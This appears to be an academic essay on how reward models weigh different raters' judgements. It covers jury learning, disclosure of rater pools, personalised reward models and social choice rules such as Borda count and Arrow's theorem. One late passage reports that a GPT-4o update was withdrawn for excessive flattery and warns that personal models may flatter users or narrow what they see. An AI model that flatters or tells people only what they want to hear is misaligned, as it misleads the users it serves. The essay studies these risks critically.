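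A different standard applies when ratings are evidence of a community's views. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's answers as a sum of its groups' answers, each weighted by the group's share of the population. The groups must not overlap and must together cover everyone. Once the developer has named the population, the weights are matters of fact. In the earlier example, where a group has 5% of the raters and 20% of the users, each of its raters should count 4.75 times as much as each rater outside it. This corrects the estimate of what users think, but the developer must still choose how to use that estimate, as with a calibrated ensemble.

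Representatives' decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees, so they do more than inform such a choice. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, and that the developer probably has to consent to follow them. Coyne counts the raters in jury learning as representatives. But by those conditions, a jury has little authority if the developer picks it and can replace it after an unwelcome verdict, however accurately the system models its members.

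Authority alone doesn't determine how to count the representatives' votes. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, especially when there are many votes and people who lose one can hope to win another. In the running example, a minority with the same preferences on every request would lose every time. That is a reason to give the minority more influence, but it doesn't show how much.

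Coyne recommends using different roles for different tasks. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, experts could judge doses, surveys could show what a community finds offensive, and representatives could decide how the chatbot handles political controversy. This would prevent some mistakes, such as removing raters who are meant to represent the public because they disagree with the designers.

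The assignments are open to dispute, though. One of Coyne's political examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne would let representatives decide this, even though the winner is a matter of fact. Someone who thinks chatbots should always state established facts would disagree. Tasks can also conflict. If helpfulness and harmlessness have separate raters, somebody must weigh one against the other, and Coyne acknowledges that designers or representatives could choose the weight, or that it could be based on evidence.

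### Equal votes and unanimous preferences

A defender of equal weights can reply that one person, one vote is not arbitrary, because it makes sense to count people equally if nobody can give a reason to count one more than another. Harsanyi offered a second argument, in which a person ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of living anyone's life in them. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to defend max-min, so the argument is not decisive, but it gives equal weights a serious moral basis.

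Equal votes would also prevent some failures. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Seth Baum suggests that giving everyone an equal say might have produced better results. An ordinary reward model has a milder version of this problem when it gives more weight to raters who complete more comparisons.

These are good reasons for a particular value judgement, but they don't remove the need to make one. Seth Baum warns that equal votes can let a majority override a minority's rights, and notes that the US Senate gives every state two seats partly to protect small states. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik also question whether a person's identity should always be irrelevant, since lived experience can shape moral judgement. People can reasonably disagree about such exceptions, but some positions are better supported than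 others.

When raters are unanimous, combining their preferences seems to require no value judgement, because no set of positive weights can overturn a unanimous preference. Seth Baum agrees that aggregation is irrelevant when people reach a consensus. Standing and measurement still matter, because people outside the pool may disagree and all the raters may share a bad habit. Consensus is also uncommon on contested material, as Ali and colleagues' data showed.

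Even a unanimous preference can rest on a mistake. Suppose two groups disagree about a new road, and a chatbot could recommend either a compromise or a binding inquiry. The compromise is worth 0.6 to each group. The inquiry is worth 1 to the group that wins it and 0 to the other. If each group is 90% sure of winning, both expect 0.9 from the inquiry and prefer it. But only one can win, so the groups will average 0.5, less than the 0.6 from the compromise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. The theorem therefore does not apply to such cases.

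### What the relocation claim establishes

Designers would not avoid the choice by giving up on combining people's judgements either. Seth Baum concedes that designers who program an AI with a fixed moral theory face similar questions. If the theory is to maximise well-being, they must decide whether to include animals or future generations, just as designers who consult people must decide whose views count. The claim that pluralistic reward models only move the choice is therefore no reason to prefer a fixed theory or an ordinary reward model.

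Critics would have to show that the remaining choice is as large and as poorly made as the one it replaced to establish the strong version of their claim. Seth Baum says that social choice can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views, but even a reduction would be a gain, so his argument doesn't show this. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but it also shows that some methods can make everyone worse off.

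The experiments also count against the strong version. Jury learning predicted Black raters' judgements almost as accurately as Asian raters'. Its predictions for an individual rater don't depend on how the developer fills the jury, so this improvement doesn't require choosing weights first. But Black raters' judgements can affect the verdict only if the developer gives them some seats.

The strong version can still be true of a particular system. A developer might try several juries and keep the one whose verdicts match its own opinions. The raters would then only extend the developer's judgement, even if the developer called them representatives. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the raters appear to share responsibility for decisions that the developer still controls.

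## Does publishing the weights answer the objection?

Publishing the weights answers part of the objection, because people can dispute a weight they can see but not one that recruitment and workloads have set without anyone noticing. But a published weight can still be unfair, and the people who object to it may have no power to change it. The largest AI companies have also disclosed little about their raters, and even a complete account of the raters would leave out other influences on a model's behaviour.

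### The case for an explicit weight

Every reward model weights its raters somehow, so publishing the weights doesn't add a value judgement. Baum and Slavkovik object that combining people's judgements moves the moral choice somewhere less visible. Publishing the weights makes that choice visible again, though it can't undo the move.

Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders whether an AI system removed their posts because its raters had different political views. With an ordinary classifier, the activist can't find out. If the platform published a jury of ten conservatives and two liberals, the activist could object to that specific split, and the platform could respond by changing it.

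An explicit choice also encourages people to give reasons. When the moderators in the jury study explained why some groups had more or less say, seven mentioned a group's experience or knowledge of the issues, and six mentioned marginalisation or past harm. Someone who disagrees can argue with either reason, but it is harder to argue with a rater pool that is 74% White because of who happened to sign up.

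A developer can publish an accurate table of raters' backgrounds and still mislead readers if some groups complete more comparisons than others. Useful documentation would give each group's share of the comparisons, broken down by subject, as well as the raters' instructions and the rule for resolving disagreements. A developer could record this in a datasheet, a proposed standard form for describing how a data set was made.

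Researchers don't always specify whose views they want to represent either. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, and only 29 met their requirement of stating both a pluralistic goal and a real population to measure it against. The other 41 weren't necessarily hiding anything, since some studied online communities or invented personas, but the count does show that a method can be pluralistic without anyone having said which people it should represent.

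### Challenging the jury

Gordon and colleagues say that disclosing a jury's composition could lead to a debate like a Batson challenge, in which one side in an American trial objects that the other removed a juror on forbidden grounds, such as race. The challenge is named after Batson v. Kentucky, a 1986 Supreme Court case about a prosecutor who removed Black jurors. If the objection is plausible, the side that removed the juror must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

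Disclosure gives a platform's users the evidence to object, but it doesn't oblige the platform to answer, and no judge can overrule the platform. The Batson rule also fits poorly here, since it forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of their race, whereas the moderators in the jury study deliberately reserved seats by race. A user who challenges a jury therefore needs a different standard for a fair composition. In the running example, a developer could honestly publish any of the three weightings, though each selects a different response.

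Gordon and colleagues also suggest making the jury software public so that anyone can see how different juries would decide. This would help users decide which verdicts are worth challenging, but a harasser could also use the software to reword an insult until the platform's jury allowed it.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled public information for the other six. The scores cover models current in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

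The table compares the share of indicators that some of the companies satisfied in two categories. The first covers how they acquired training data, including data from people they paid. The second covers their rules for how a model should behave and related information, such as the model's standing instructions.

| Company | Data acquisition | Model behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
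| Google | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

Only three of the twelve data-acquisition indicators concern data that people produced for the model. They cover the data's main sources, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the entry for instructions reads "Not disclosed". OpenAI also scored zero on the indicator for pay, location and protections.

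None of the 100 indicators specifically covers raters' demographic backgrounds, how a company resolves their disagreements, or how much weight it gives each group. A company could therefore get a perfect score without disclosing those weights. IBM's full marks for data acquisition show that a company can be much more open than its rivals, but they don't show that outsiders could work out whose judgements prevail in its models.

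Some companies may have no raters to describe. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 index, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. If an AI model judges the responses instead, a table of raters would be empty, but the model's judgements would still favour some people's views over others'.

The leading laboratories used to publish more. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described where its contractors lived, how it selected them and how often they agreed. In the same year, as Coyne recounts, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with the company. Even so, Coyne finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

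### What published rules leave to raters

Companies might reply that their published rules matter more than who applies them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tested how far such rules determine raters' choices. They use "discretion" to mean a rater's freedom to decide which response is better, by analogy with a judge's freedom to interpret the law.

They took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", and two public collections of comparisons. For each pair of responses, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one.

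When the principles agreed on a response, the raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data on harmlessness and 14.4% of the time in the other collection. The raters hadn't been given these principles, so their choices don't show that they broke their instructions. GPT-4o may also have misread some cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the same consensus 9.3% of the time in the Anthropic data, although it was allowed to express no preference. Even so, someone who read only the principles would often have predicted the raters' choices wrongly.

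Buyl and colleagues also measured which principles won when two conflicted. Their formula has the same form as the one that turns raters' choices into scores, with principles in place of responses:

P(a rater sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

If raters side with "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" in 73% of conflicts between the two, the fitted weight for "reject cruelty" is about one point higher. In the Anthropic data, raters gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech, which is consistent with the data set's focus on avoiding harm.

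A developer can estimate these weights even if nobody chose them. Buyl and colleagues want developers to publish such measurements alongside their models and data sets, record the reasons for difficult judgements, and provide for human review. But the weights describe how the rater pool as a whole ranked the principles, so a developer would need to fit them separately for each group of raters to show whose priorities prevailed.

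### Influences that the weights leave out

The finished system may rank the principles differently from its reward model. Buyl and colleagues measured the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in a different order. On the Anthropic data, a reward model based on Llama-3 8B, a small open language model, differed from the raters on 14.3% of pairs. A language model trained with that reward model differed from the raters on 71.2%, almost the same as the 69.0% before training. The pattern was similar for a second language model, and for both models on the other data set.

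This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers asked the language models to choose between responses, whereas the training had taught them to write responses. The Llama model went against unanimous principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at the comparison task. But the results show that a developer can't assume the finished system has learned the reward model's priorities.

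The running example shows one way that published weights can fail to predict behaviour. Suppose a developer publishes equal weights for the two groups. B then has the highest average score, at 0.55 against 0.5 for A and C. But suppose the starting model gives A in 80% of answers and B and C in 10% each. With β at 5, training multiplies B's probability relative to the others by

exp(5 × (0.55 − 0.5)) ≈ 1.28

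The finished system gives A in about 78% of answers and B in about 12%, even though the published weights are accurate and favour B. To predict this, an outsider would also need the starting probabilities and β.

The choice of responses to compare can also reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of the three colours. A company's staff can influence the labels too. Coyne notes that OpenAI answered its raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack. A table of raters' backgrounds would not show what the staff told them.

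### Blaming the jury

Disclosure can also help a company avoid responsibility. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could blame the jury for unpopular decisions and use it to avoid taking a position on policy. Their design leaves open who selects the jury, which comments go to it, and how much its verdict counts relative to those of human moderators and other software.

Suppose a platform publishes the makeup of a balanced jury but sends the jury only 5% of comments and leaves the rest to an ordinary classifier. The platform can truthfully say that it uses a representative jury, even though the jury's makeup doesn't affect 95% of decisions. Publishing the rules for sending comments to the jury would expose this, but the platform would still choose those rules.

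Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation deploying a classifier remains responsible for its decisions. Treating raters as experts or representatives can make that responsibility less clear, because it gives the designers a reason not to overrule the raters. Coyne suggests it may be better to keep responsibility with the developers so that somebody answers for any harm.

### What disclosure costs the raters

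To publish a jury's composition, a developer must know who the raters are. Gordon and colleagues point out that sexual orientation, for example, may matter for a diverse jury but is highly private. An attacker might identify raters by matching the data to other records.

A public version of the jury software could reveal opinions as well as identities. Suppose a jury of twelve men gives a comment an average score of 0.70, and replacing one of them with someone from a narrowly defined group raises it to 0.85. The new juror's predicted score must be 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 points higher than the departing man's. If his score was average, the new juror's is about 2.5. If the group has few members, a visitor who knows who they are could learn roughly how the system expects each of them to react. The software doesn't let users draw jurors from groups with too few raters, which reduces this risk but also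 stops users from testing juries with more members of those groups.

Developers can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. The same amount of noise distorts a small group's figures more than a large one's, so the results would be least reliable for the minorities that juries are often meant to protect. Gordon and colleagues leave open how to balance privacy and accountability, and suggest warning raters that others may be able to recover their personal details.

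### Does disclosure change anything?

The jury study gives some evidence that people choose differently when they have to make the choice openly. The moderators chose juries that were much more diverse than the rater pool, but the platform was imaginary, so they had no employer to satisfy and no angry users to face. The study also tested the effect of asking people to choose, not of publishing their choice.

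Outside pressure can increase disclosure, at least for a time. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the organisers began asking companies to submit reports. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) say the index probably contributed to the improvement, but they list the labour behind training data among the subjects developers generally remained opaque about.

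The average then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stricter standards may explain part of the fall, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Because disclosure is voluntary, companies can also withdraw it. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, which it had published the year before. The index measures only what companies reveal, so a rising score would not show that any of them had changed whose judgements count.

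There is little evidence on whether disclosure makes decisions seem more legitimate. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators and ordinary platform users how willing they would be to accept the authority of jury learning, compared with a conventional algorithm. The results are in a supplement. Whatever they show, the comparison could not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two systems also differed in how they modelled raters and who chose the mix. The survey also asked participants to design a jury, and people may trust a system more after choosing its jurors.

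Researchers could test directly whether disclosure increases trust by showing two groups of users the same decisions by the same jury and telling only one group who was on it. Disclosure might even reduce trust, because some users would learn that the jury included nobody like them.

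## Can users set the weights for themselves?

A user who finds nobody similar on a published jury could have their own reward model instead. If a chatbot learns what each user likes, it doesn't have to trade one person's preferences against another's. In the running example, majority users would get A and minority users would get C, so both groups would average 1. Always answering A gives the minority 0, and the max-min policy gives both groups 0.55.

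Letting users set the weights is a good reply to the critics when a response affects only the person who asked for it. But most tests on real people show small gains over a pooled model. Someone also still has to decide whose judgements count in the shared training data, in the default for new users, and in any answer that affects someone else.

### Choosing after seeing the user

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. If a system that treats everyone alike always gives the more popular answer, it disappoints 49% of users every time. If it instead gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, it disappoints everyone about half the time.

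A system with accurate information about each user's preferences can match them at least as well as one without it. Suppose half the users prefer the first of two answers 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time. Giving everyone the first answer matches users' preferences 55% of the time. Giving each half the answer it usually prefers matches them 85% of the time.

The advantage depends on identifying each user's group correctly. If the system mistook 35% of each group in the A, B, C example for members of the other group, both groups would average 0.65. The overall average would then be lower than the 0.7 from always answering A, although the minority would still be much better off.

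### How the weights are estimated

Training a separate reward model for each user typically takes thousands of comparisons per person, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, need far fewer because they write each user's reward as a weighted mix of K shared functions:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + w_u2 × φ_2(x, y) + … + w_uK × φ_K(x, y)

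Here x is the request, y is the response, and user u's weights are at least zero and add up to 1. A developer's mixture of rewards has the same form, but these weights describe one person. The method has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many raters and record who made each one.
2. Fit the shared functions and every rater's weights together, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.
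3. For a new user, keep the shared functions fixed and fit only the weights to a few of that user's choices.

The system can then write several answers to a request and show the user the one with the highest personal score.

Suppose one function rewards detail and the other rewards warmth. The first of two responses scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and the second scores 1 and 2. If a user's weights are w on detail and 1 − w on warmth, the first response leads by 3w − 1 points, so a user with equal weights picks it 62% of the time. Now suppose a new user picks the second response. That choice becomes more probable as w falls, so the best fit to this single choice sets w to zero and models the user as caring only about warmth.

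Researchers have several ways to prevent such overreactions. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts every user with the same learned weights and adjusts those weights slightly for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a range of possible preferences, which narrows as the user makes more choices.

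Two earlier methods represent users differently. PAL gives each user an ideal point, a mixture of shared prototypes, and scores responses higher the closer they lie to it. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a second network to turn a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input.

All these methods use an algorithm to infer the weights rather than having users set them directly. Bose and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to specify the weights they want. Shenfeld and colleagues compared inferred weights with instructions that participants in the PRISM study had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed the instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while answers chosen with weights fitted to just five choices beat ordinary answers 76.7% of the time. AI models judged the answers in place of the participants,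 so the result is only suggestive.

### How well personal models predict

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 643 PRISM participants left out of training. Given about four comparisons from each participant, LoRe predicted their other choices with 71% accuracy, ten percentage points higher than a pooled model. Two later studies repeated the comparison and found no such gain. The table shows accuracy for new users.

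| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| The later study's own method | – | 64.9% | 61.6% |

The three studies used different models and divided the participants differently, so figures can be compared only within a column. In both retests, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model. The newer methods beat it by 0.7 and 1.4 points in their inventors' own tests. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so these gains could shrink when others repeat the work.

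More feedback helps only a little. When Cai and colleagues used 50 comparisons from each new user on a collection of Reddit summaries, the pooled model reached 67.8%, LoRe 68.6% and their own method 69.0%.

Gains are larger with simulated users, whose tastes researchers can make as different as they like. Lee and colleagues raised accuracy from 90.5% to 95.1% on one such data set. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. Their model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after ten comparisons and adapted well after 30. Real people would probably need more than 30, because they contradict themselves and the simulated users did not.

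A developer can save users some effort by choosing the questions carefully. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair of responses that would most reduce their uncertainty about a user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The team also tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is the most encouraging result from real people. A comparison with answers personalised for a different volunteer would show how much of the gain came from matching individual tastes rather than from a style most people liked.

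Larger general-purpose models don't remove the need for personal data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area.

Averages can also hide people the model serves badly. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' method was right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Some of this is bad luck, because any group picked for low scores will include unlucky people. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the bottom tenth would still score about 37%. So the figure is weak evidence that the model misunderstands a particular kind of user.

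### The pool behind a personal model

The shared functions come from a rater pool and limit new users just as they limit new jurors. If every shared function scores response X above response Y, every mixture does too, so no set of LoRe weights can represent a user who prefers Y. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, which uses personal reward models as jurors, allows negative weights so that it can represent people who dislike what others like. Even then, the weights can only represent tastes that are some combination of the functions' scores, and Cai and colleagues use just two functions.

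Collecting more data from the same raters can't fully solve this. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across all users. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the error varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average error varies between people. Extra comparisons per rater reduce only the part that comes from V_within. If V_within is 0.09 and V_between is 0.01, then 1,000 raters with one comparison each give the same value as 100 raters with unlimited comparisons. The bound assumes that the developer draws raters at random from the users, so it doesn't cover people whom recruiters never reach.

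The developer must also decide how much each rater counts when fitting the shared functions. Bose and colleagues average each person's errors before adding them up, so a rater with many comparisons counts no more than one with few. Cai and colleagues give more weight to people whose choices are hard to predict. With their settings, a rater whose error is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. This weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by only 0.7 percentage points, from 37.2% to 37.9%. It could also give extra weight to careless raters, who are hard to predict because they click at random.

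New users then need a default. Suppose 70% of a system's users belong to the majority group, and the system uses that share to give each new user the response with the highest expected score, so everyone starts with A. The system then has a user choose between A and C. C scores one point higher than A for minority users and one point lower for majority users, so minority users pick C 73% of the time and majority users pick it 27% of the time.

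- After one choice of C, the chance that the user belongs to the majority falls from 70% to 46%, and the system switches to B.
- After a second choice of C on a similar request, the chance falls to 24%, and the system switches to C.

If the minority were only 5% of users, a member would have to choose C four times to get it, while majority users get their favourite without doing anything. Cai and colleagues accept that developers can't expect every user to give feedback, and minority users who give none would keep getting A. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns of a related inequality, in which people comfortable with technology gain most from personalisation.

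### Answers that affect other people

Some decisions can't differ between users. Baum and Slavkovik's platform must either keep the "Napalm Girl" photograph online or remove it. It could hide the post from users who object, but that would not protect the dignity of the woman in the picture if everyone else could still see it.

Other answers can differ between users but affect people who never asked for them. In the earlier example of the applicant with a foreign-sounding name, proportional matching could give discriminatory advice to landlords at random, including many who would ignore it. A personal model would give it to the landlords who want it and are most likely to act on it. The applicants' judgements would have no weight, because the model learns only from the landlord.

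Personal models can also make compromise harder. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count, and therefore ordinary reward modelling, tends to favour responses that no group strongly objects to. If two parents ask their own chatbots how to divide the childcare, each could receive a plan that suits only the parent who asked, and they would still have to agree on one.

Even private settings can conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for collective choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimal form of liberty, in which at least two people each have the final say on one private matter. His example was who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise with chatbots.

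Suppose two colleagues can each allow or block crude religious jokes in their own chatbot. One is devout, and the other enjoys such jokes. They rank three outcomes as follows:

| Rank | Devout colleague | Joking colleague |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody sees the jokes | Only the devout colleague sees them |
| Second | Only the devout colleague sees them | Only the joking colleague sees them |
| Third | Only the joking colleague sees them | Nobody sees the jokes |

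The devout colleague would rather put up with the jokes than let the other enjoy them, and the joking colleague thinks the devout one needs to loosen up. If each controls their own setting, the devout colleague blocks the jokes and only the joking colleague sees them. But both would prefer that only the devout colleague saw them.

Many people would reply that neither colleague's setting is the other's business. Sen took the result as a reason to question the unanimity rule. That response is sensible, but it requires the developer to ignore some preferences because they concern other people's lives. At least in cases like this, it also means giving up Harsanyi's third condition, that the overall ranking must follow unanimous preferences.

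### When users' choices harm them

A personal model can also serve its user badly by following the user's tastes too closely. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a frank review of their work and 40% prefer flattery. A pooled model would favour frankness for everyone, while a personal model would flatter the 40% who may need frankness most.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal had weakened its existing checks on flattery. The episode shows that users' approval can be a poor guide to what helps them, but it is only indirect evidence about personal models, because those ratings trained one model for everybody.

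Personalisation could narrow the information people see in a similar way. If a user keeps rejecting answers that include counterarguments, a model fitted to those choices will stop selecting such answers, whether the arguments were weak or merely unwelcome. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* lists echo chambers and social polarisation among the risks. Sorensen and colleagues, who support customisation, also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. The accuracy tests above can't detect either problem, because a model that perfectly predicts someone's taste for flattery or one-sided answers gets a perfect score.

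### Who sets the limits?

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three levels of control. National or international rules would set the outer limits, organisations would add their own, and users would personalise the system within both. Users could then choose its tone or outlook but could not remove every safeguard.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, had a similar structure in 2025. Users could change defaults such as tone, businesses building on the models could restrict what their users changed, and neither could override OpenAI's highest-level rules. Users could therefore set for themselves only what OpenAI had left open to them.

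A developer can enforce a limit by blocking some responses or by adding a safety score to everyone's personal reward. Barreto and colleagues suggest that their model could easily include such scores, along with others for helpfulness and factual accuracy. But an added score may not work as a firm limit. If a user's own reward favours an unsafe response by two points, and the safety score favours the alternative by one, the developer must give safety a weight above two to change the answer. The developer would need a higher weight for users who prefer the unsafe response more strongly.

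Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which attributes users may change can be subjective or arbitrary. These limits can also hurt only one group. Suppose a developer blocks C in the running example. Majority users still get A and lose nothing, while minority users get B and their satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.5. If C helps people commit fraud, the minority has no good complaint, but if C only offends the majority, the minority alone loses from the block, and a majority vote on the limits would probably keep the block in place.

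## Can social choice theory or a representative public settle the weights?

Social choice theory can narrow the choice of weights but can't settle it. It identifies methods with faults that almost nobody would defend, and shows which principles each remaining method satisfies. People must then decide which principles matter most. A representative public could make that decision with more authority than a developer, but someone first has to choose who belongs to it and how its members vote.

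In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose a rule for combining feedback based on its known properties, instead of accepting whichever one the training formula implies. They expect this to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance.

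The main proposal changes one step of RLHF. Several raters rank the same responses, and a specified voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model is trained. In another version, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate a response, and the rule combines the predictions. A third version drops reinforcement learning and holds a simulated vote each time the system answers a request.

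A developer might, for example, want a rule that gives raters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third rater can report 0 and pull the average down from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median would also stay at 6 if the third rater sincerely thought the response deserved 0.

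Baum and Slavkovik aim their relocation argument partly at this proposal. But Conitzer and colleagues also regard it as an open question who gives feedback and whether everyone should count equally. The two sides disagree more about how far social choice theory can help to answer it.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Social choice theory is most useful for identifying faults that no one would excuse, whatever their moral outlook. If every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher. Borda count always does this, but a linear reward model, which scores each response with a weighted sum of fixed features, may not. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this failure can occur with Bradley-Terry training and a wide class of similar methods, even if every rater compares every pair.

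The running example can show how this happens. Again, 70% of raters rank A above B above C, and the other 30% rank them in reverse. Suppose we add C′, a slightly edited version of C that both groups prefer to C, and that the majority puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 10 on the second, while the minority puts −1 on the first and ignores the second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
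|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 11 | −1 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The best Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.29 and 0.42. The edit therefore changes the fitted score by

−0.1 × 0.29 + 0.02 × 0.42 ≈ −0.02

so the model prefers C, although every rater prefers C′. C and C′ have nearly identical features, so getting their order wrong hardly increases the training loss, and the larger differences between the other responses determine the weights.

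Ge and colleagues prove that every linear method that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their own rule avoids this. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it considers only the responses that a linear model could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Of these, it picks the one that wins the most pairings. The rule is guaranteed to work only if a linear model could reproduce each rater's own ranking.

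Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the same failure can occur in more flexible models, including polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, so they apply unanimity to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response could then score lower than another despite being both more helpful and less toxic. They also prove that linear models respect unanimity under suitable conditions, including that the compared responses are equally far apart in every pair and that their differences point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Real data won't meet these conditions, but the proof suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which responses to compare.

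Developers can also penalise the model for such errors. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, trained a linear model with a penalty for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On a collection of real preferences, it contradicted about 16% fewer than an ordinary linear model did.

A developer can fix this fault without deciding whose views count, since nobody objects to ranking C′ above C. But the groups disagree about A and C, so unanimity can't settle that choice.

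### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory in 1951 with a proof about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. He considered three requirements:

1. The rule produces a complete ranking, with no cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

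With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all three. One person's preferences then decide the collective ranking, whatever anyone else wants.

Any other rule must break at least one requirement. Borda count breaks the third: in the earlier example of five people and three colours, red beats blue only because green is also on the list. A majority vote on each pair meets the second and third requirements but can produce a cycle, which breaks the first.

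Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to relax the third requirement, which makes many rules available. They give an example with 23 voters, here relabelled as raters judging responses X, Y and Z.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Borda count awards two points for a first choice and one for a second, which gives Z 25 points, Y 24 and X 20, so Z wins. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority result for each pair. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. To break this cycle, the method drops the narrowest result, X's win over Y, so Y comes first.

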